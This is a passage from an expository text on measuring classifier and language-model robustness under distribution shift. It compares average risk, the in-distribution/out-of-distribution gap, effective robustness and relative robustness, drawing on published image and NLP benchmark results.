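The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. If w is 1 and b is −ln 2, for example, the shift halves those odds for every ordinary model. Taori and colleagues compare two hypothetical models, and the table adds the effective robustness each would have under this shift.

| | First model | Second model |
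|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy (%) | 80 | 90 |
| OOD accuracy (%) | 75 | 76 |
| Average risk (%) | 25 | 24 |
| ID–OOD gap (points) | 5 | 14 |
| OOD accuracy expected from the line (%) | 66.7 | 81.8 |
| Effective robustness (points) | +8.3 | −5.8 |

They would call the first model more robust, although the second makes slightly fewer errors on the shifted data. Someone choosing a model for users needs the average risk, which is how often those users will get a wrong answer. The gap helps someone who has only a held-out score decide how far to discount it. Effective robustness helps researchers tell whether a training method did more than raise ordinary accuracy.

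Rearranging the last formula gives

R_Q(f) = 1 − β(acc_ID(f)) − ρ(f),

so a developer can lower the average risk either by moving a model up along the line or by lifting it above the line. Users benefit equally from both.

### A constant answer and a wide gap

A classifier that labels every text "positive" has an accuracy of one third in any domain where three labels are equally common. The gap between its in-distribution and OOD accuracy is therefore zero, although its average risk is 66.7%. Its effective robustness is also misleading. If the shift is expected to halve the odds of a correct answer, the expected OOD accuracy is 20%, which gives the classifier an effective robustness of 13 points. This happens because the line used to predict OOD accuracy is extended to models that only guess, while a shift can't make a constant answer less accurate if the labels stay balanced.

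The natural language inference results from BOSS come close to this case. The table shows results for T5-3B used in three ways and for OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with training examples in the prompt. The last three columns weight the three OOD test sets equally.

| Model | Accuracy on MNLI (%) | Mean OOD accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Average risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, zero-shot | 35.4 | 39.0 | −3.6 | 61.0 |
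| T5-3B, fine-tuned on five examples | 33.2 | 31.3 | 1.9 | 68.7 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned on all the data | 90.6 | 51.9 | 38.7 | 48.1 |
| text-davinci-003, prompted | 71.2 | 53.2 | 18.0 | 46.8 |

Fully fine-tuned T5-3B has by far the widest gap, yet its average risk is the lowest of the three ways of using T5-3B. Zero-shot T5-3B has no gap because its in-distribution accuracy was already very low. It scored 46.29% on the contracts in ContractNLI, exactly the same as T0-3B, which suggests that both models gave one answer for every example. The gap sometimes agrees with average risk, since text-davinci-003 has both a narrower gap and a lower risk than fine-tuned T5-3B. But a gap is hard to interpret without also knowing one of the two accuracies.

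One remedy is to require accuracy as well. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) counts an image classifier as robust only if it is at least 75% accurate on ImageNet and keeps at least 90% of that accuracy under shift. This excludes the constant classifier but can still favour a model with a higher risk. Under natural shifts, CLIP-ViT-L-14 kept 93.8% of its 75.5% accuracy and qualified, while EfficientNet-L2 kept 80.7% of its 88.3% and did not. These figures imply OOD accuracies of about 70.9% for CLIP-ViT-L-14 and 71.3% for EfficientNet-L2.

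Taori and colleagues have a different safeguard. They point out that a training method could raise effective robustness while lowering both accuracies, which would help nobody. They therefore also report relative robustness,

τ(f′) = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f),

where f′ is the model trained with the method and f the same model without it. Some image models trained to resist adversarial changes show why this is necessary. On slightly different frames of the same video, they had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their average relative robustness was −8.5 points for one common network design. They were less accurate to start with, so the line predicted very little of them.

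### The linear trend

Effective robustness is meaningful only if ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy for ordinary models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this on images with more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They varied the models' design, size, training time and amount of training data. They then plotted each model's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one, using the probit scale, which is based on the normal distribution and is very similar to the logit scale.

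On many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a line. R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs) and tested on a newly collected version of its test set. It was 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images from later years. More training data or longer training only moved a model along the line.

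The bound of Ben-David and colleagues cannot explain such regularity. It only limits how far the two accuracies can be apart, so it makes a precise prediction only when they are nearly equal. Miller and colleagues found accuracies that differed considerably and were still predictable. They offer a simple model of how this can happen. Suppose that there are two classes, that the inputs are vectors of d numbers, and that each class forms a round cloud, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other, with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ is then right with probability Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Let the shift move the centre to αμ + κΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and multiply the spread by γ. Substituting these into the formula gives

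Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (κ / (γσ)) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term is close to zero, which leaves a straight line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy gets about 81.5% after the shift and one with 99% gets about 94.8%.

The argument requires Δ to be unrelated to the classifier. An adversary who chooses Δ after seeing the classifier can break the trend. Pretraining can also break it if the pretraining data contain information about the shift, and such models may be above the line. In the experiments, models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for satellite images but were on a different line for photographs of wild animals.

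Some shifts showed no clear trend. In the Camelyon17 data set, the task is to find tumours in images of breast-cancer tissue from several hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of only 0.44, which rose to 0.93 when the noise varied in the same directions as the images.

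Where the line holds, it can also be used to check how well particular training methods work. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to artificial changes, such as blur and noise, was at most weakly related to robustness to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data was the only method that helped on several natural shifts. The gain was typically one or two percentage points, and some models trained on 100 times the usual data gained nothing.

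### Three patterns in language

All of these results are for images. Yuan and colleagues looked for the same trend in BOSS, varying the size of T5 and DeBERTa models, the number of training examples, the training time and the number of trainable parameters. They found three patterns and one exception.

| Pattern as ID performance rises | Training set | OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| OOD performance rises along a line | Amazon | DynaSent, SemEval, SST |
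| | Few-NERD | CoNLL, E-NER, WNUT |
| | Civil Comments | Implicit Hate, ToxiGen |
| It rises slowly, then faster (piecewise linear) | SQuAD | AdversarialQA, NewsQA, SearchQA |
| It falls, then rises (V-shaped) | MNLI | ANLI, ContractNLI, WANLI |
| It falls (the exception) | Civil Comments | AdvCivil |

The straight lines are usually flatter than the diagonal, so each point of accuracy gained in-distribution brings less than a point out-of-distribution. The gap between the two accuracies therefore widens as models improve, even though their average risk falls. A developer who chose models to minimise the gap would choose the weaker ones.

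For question answering, Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts that work on SQuAD and only later learn the task itself, which is when OOD performance starts to climb. The bend is sharpest for SearchQA and mildest for NewsQA. They explain the V shape similarly, suggesting that a model of middling ability gets better at a distracting task, such as spotting shared words, and does worse on new data until it is good enough to ignore the distracting task. The attacks behind AdvCivil keep a comment's meaning but remove many misleading cues, so the more a model has learned to depend on those cues, the worse it does.

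The evidence for these shapes is weaker than for the lines in vision. Yuan and colleagues removed outlying points by hand to make the fits clearer, which also makes the patterns look more regular than the data are. Each sentiment plot contains two lines, a shallow one mostly for the smallest T5 and a steep one for the larger versions. The V for ANLI lies roughly between 28% and 38% accuracy, where guessing would give about 33%. The V could also arise partly because ANLI's items were selected for having fooled earlier models.

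A much larger comparison for question answering gives more support to the simple view. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) evaluated over 350 models on 16 data sets. In many cases, ID performance alone determined OOD performance, whatever the model's design. Training methods meant to improve robustness brought no significant gain, which agrees with the results for the five methods in BOSS. However, zero-shot use and in-context learning were more robust than full fine-tuning.

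But even for question answering, models can deviate from the line. In the 2020 tests on new SQuAD-style questions, XLNet and XLNet-123 scored within 0.2 points of each other on SQuAD but 4 points apart on Amazon reviews. Their in-distribution SQuAD scores would not have helped a developer choose between them.

### Learning from fewer examples

One possible reason for the advantage of zero-shot use is that a model can't pick up the quirks of training examples it has never seen. If so, models that need fewer examples to reach a given ID accuracy should also be more robust. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested this on 14 data sets in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* Because two models are hard to train to exactly the same ID accuracy, they trained each model on subsets of different sizes and interpolated between the results to get a curve of OOD against ID accuracy. A higher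 curve means a more robust model.

They tried three changes, each of which let models learn from fewer examples. The first was prompt-based fine-tuning, which phrases the task in ordinary language so the model can use what it learned in pretraining. The others were using a larger version of BERT and pretraining RoBERTa on more text, from 10 million to 1 billion tokens. The table shows the effect on robustness, averaged over the OOD test sets for each task.

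| Change | Natural language inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | Better, up to about 1,000 examples | Better, up to about 130 examples | Not tested |
| Larger model | Little change | Better | Little change |
| More pretraining text | Better | Better | Little change |

Learning from fewer examples only sometimes goes with robustness. Robustness also varies between test sets, which the averages don't show. More pretraining text did not improve average robustness in question answering, but it did help on questions about biomedical texts. Larger models were less robust when trained on single sentences from SST-2 and tested on paragraph-long reviews from IMDb. They were more accurate on SST-2 but no better at handling texts much longer than those they were trained on.

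Liu and colleagues also found that zero-shot models were no more robust than models with prompt-based fine-tuning, and sometimes less. This seems to contradict the question-answering result, but Awadalla and colleagues compared zero-shot models with fully fine-tuned ones, whereas Liu and colleagues compared them with models fine-tuned on prompts, and on different tasks. The language models in both studies date from 2022 or earlier, so neither study shows how much we can learn about current models from their ID accuracy. Current models score too high on many of these data sets to be told apart.

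### When higher ID accuracy means lower OOD accuracy

The coloured digits from the experiments on worst-case risk show how ID and OOD accuracy can move in opposite directions. A digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time everywhere, while its colour does so 85% of the time on average in training and 10% in the test domain. A classifier that follows the colour for a randomly chosen fraction s of the images, and the shape for the rest, has

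acc_ID = 75% + 10s points and acc_OOD = 75% − 65s points.

Every point gained in-distribution (ID) comes with a loss of 6.5 points out-of-distribution (OOD). *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for linear regression. If a feature's relation to the answer changes enough between the two distributions, adding that feature to the model lowers the ID loss and raises the OOD loss.

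They also looked for such trade-offs in real data, beginning with Camelyon17. They retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained networks, with ten random starting points each and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, the classifiers with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy, although the ID accuracies varied very little. They then trained another 24,000 classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. Their ID accuracies varied much more, and the inverse trend became obvious, often alongside a positive one. Using different methods, they found inverse correlations of varying strength on four of five other data sets, including one of scientific papers from different years.

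Researchers disagree about how often accuracy and robustness are inversely correlated. A large 2022 study by Wenzel and colleagues covered many data sets and reported no trade-off between the two. Teney and colleagues argue that such studies were unlikely to find one because they mostly compared fully trained models of different designs. In their own experiments, the inverse correlation disappeared when they plotted only the classifiers with ten passes of training and put all ten networks in one plot. They also offer a second explanation, attributed to Mania and Sra, that most benchmarks contain only mild shifts. They concede that the frequency of inverse correlations is difficult to estimate.

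Both sides could be right, because they sample different models. Someone comparing finished models from several developers will probably see a positive correlation on most data sets. Someone deciding when to stop training one model, or which of many similar versions to keep, is more likely to see an inverse one. Developers usually make these decisions by ID accuracy, so they may discard the version with the lowest average risk. They could check for this with a small labelled data set from another domain.

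The clearest cases in language come from natural language inference, where shortcuts are common. Teney and colleagues found an inverse pattern in published results for three inference benchmarks, but a positive correlation in results by the same researchers for question answering. They also cite a study by McCoy and colleagues in which BERT models that differed only in random seed did about equally well on MNLI but very differently on HANS. These results fit those in BOSS, where inference was the only task with a V on every test set.

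Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can also make the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy negative. For linear classifiers, they prove a lower bound on the OOD error under these conditions.

### Models with different training data

Effective robustness was designed for models that share a training set. If they don't, it is unclear which data should count as in-distribution (ID), and the choice can change which models appear more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image classifiers trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. It tested both groups on ImageNet-V2, a newer version of the ImageNet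 test set. The YFCC models appeared more robust when the ID test set was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when it came from YFCC.

The reason is that a model tends to do worse on an ID test that doesn't match its training data. The line then predicts a low OOD accuracy, which the model easily exceeds. The correction is to use one ID test set for each training distribution and fit a plane instead of a line:

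β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b),

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc₁(f), acc₂(f)),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies on the two ID test sets. To fit the plane, Shi and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of the two data sets in different proportions.

The correction removed most of the apparent differences. Models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points with ImageNet as the only ID test and 0.00 with both ID tests. On ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as drawings, R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982. The plane also worked fairly well for existing models that were not used to fit it. For downloaded models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. Most of the advantage that other researchers had attributed to a new kind of training came from the choice of ID test.

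The comparison between T5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo has the same weakness. GPT-3.5 Turbo was 5 points less accurate than T5-large on Amazon reviews and 18 points more accurate on tweets, so it would probably lie far above a line fitted to models trained on those reviews. But the reviews were the training distribution only for T5. If tweets were the ID test and reviews the OOD test, T5 might well lie above the line instead.

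Correcting for this would require an ID test set that matches GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data, which OpenAI has not published. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs full knowledge of the training distributions, and they leave language to future work. The method also takes more compute with each additional training set, because fitting the baseline requires more models. It assumes that the ID test sets are much closer to one another than to the OOD data, which is doubtful for a model trained on most kinds of public text. The ID–OOD gap has the same problem, since it also depends on which data count as in-distribution.

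Relative robustness, τ, does not include ID accuracy, so a developer can measure it even when a model's pretraining data is undisclosed. The developer tests the original model f and the fine-tuned model f′ on the same new items from several domains. Weighting the domains by Q makes τ equal to the reduction in average risk, R_Q(f) − R_Q(f′).
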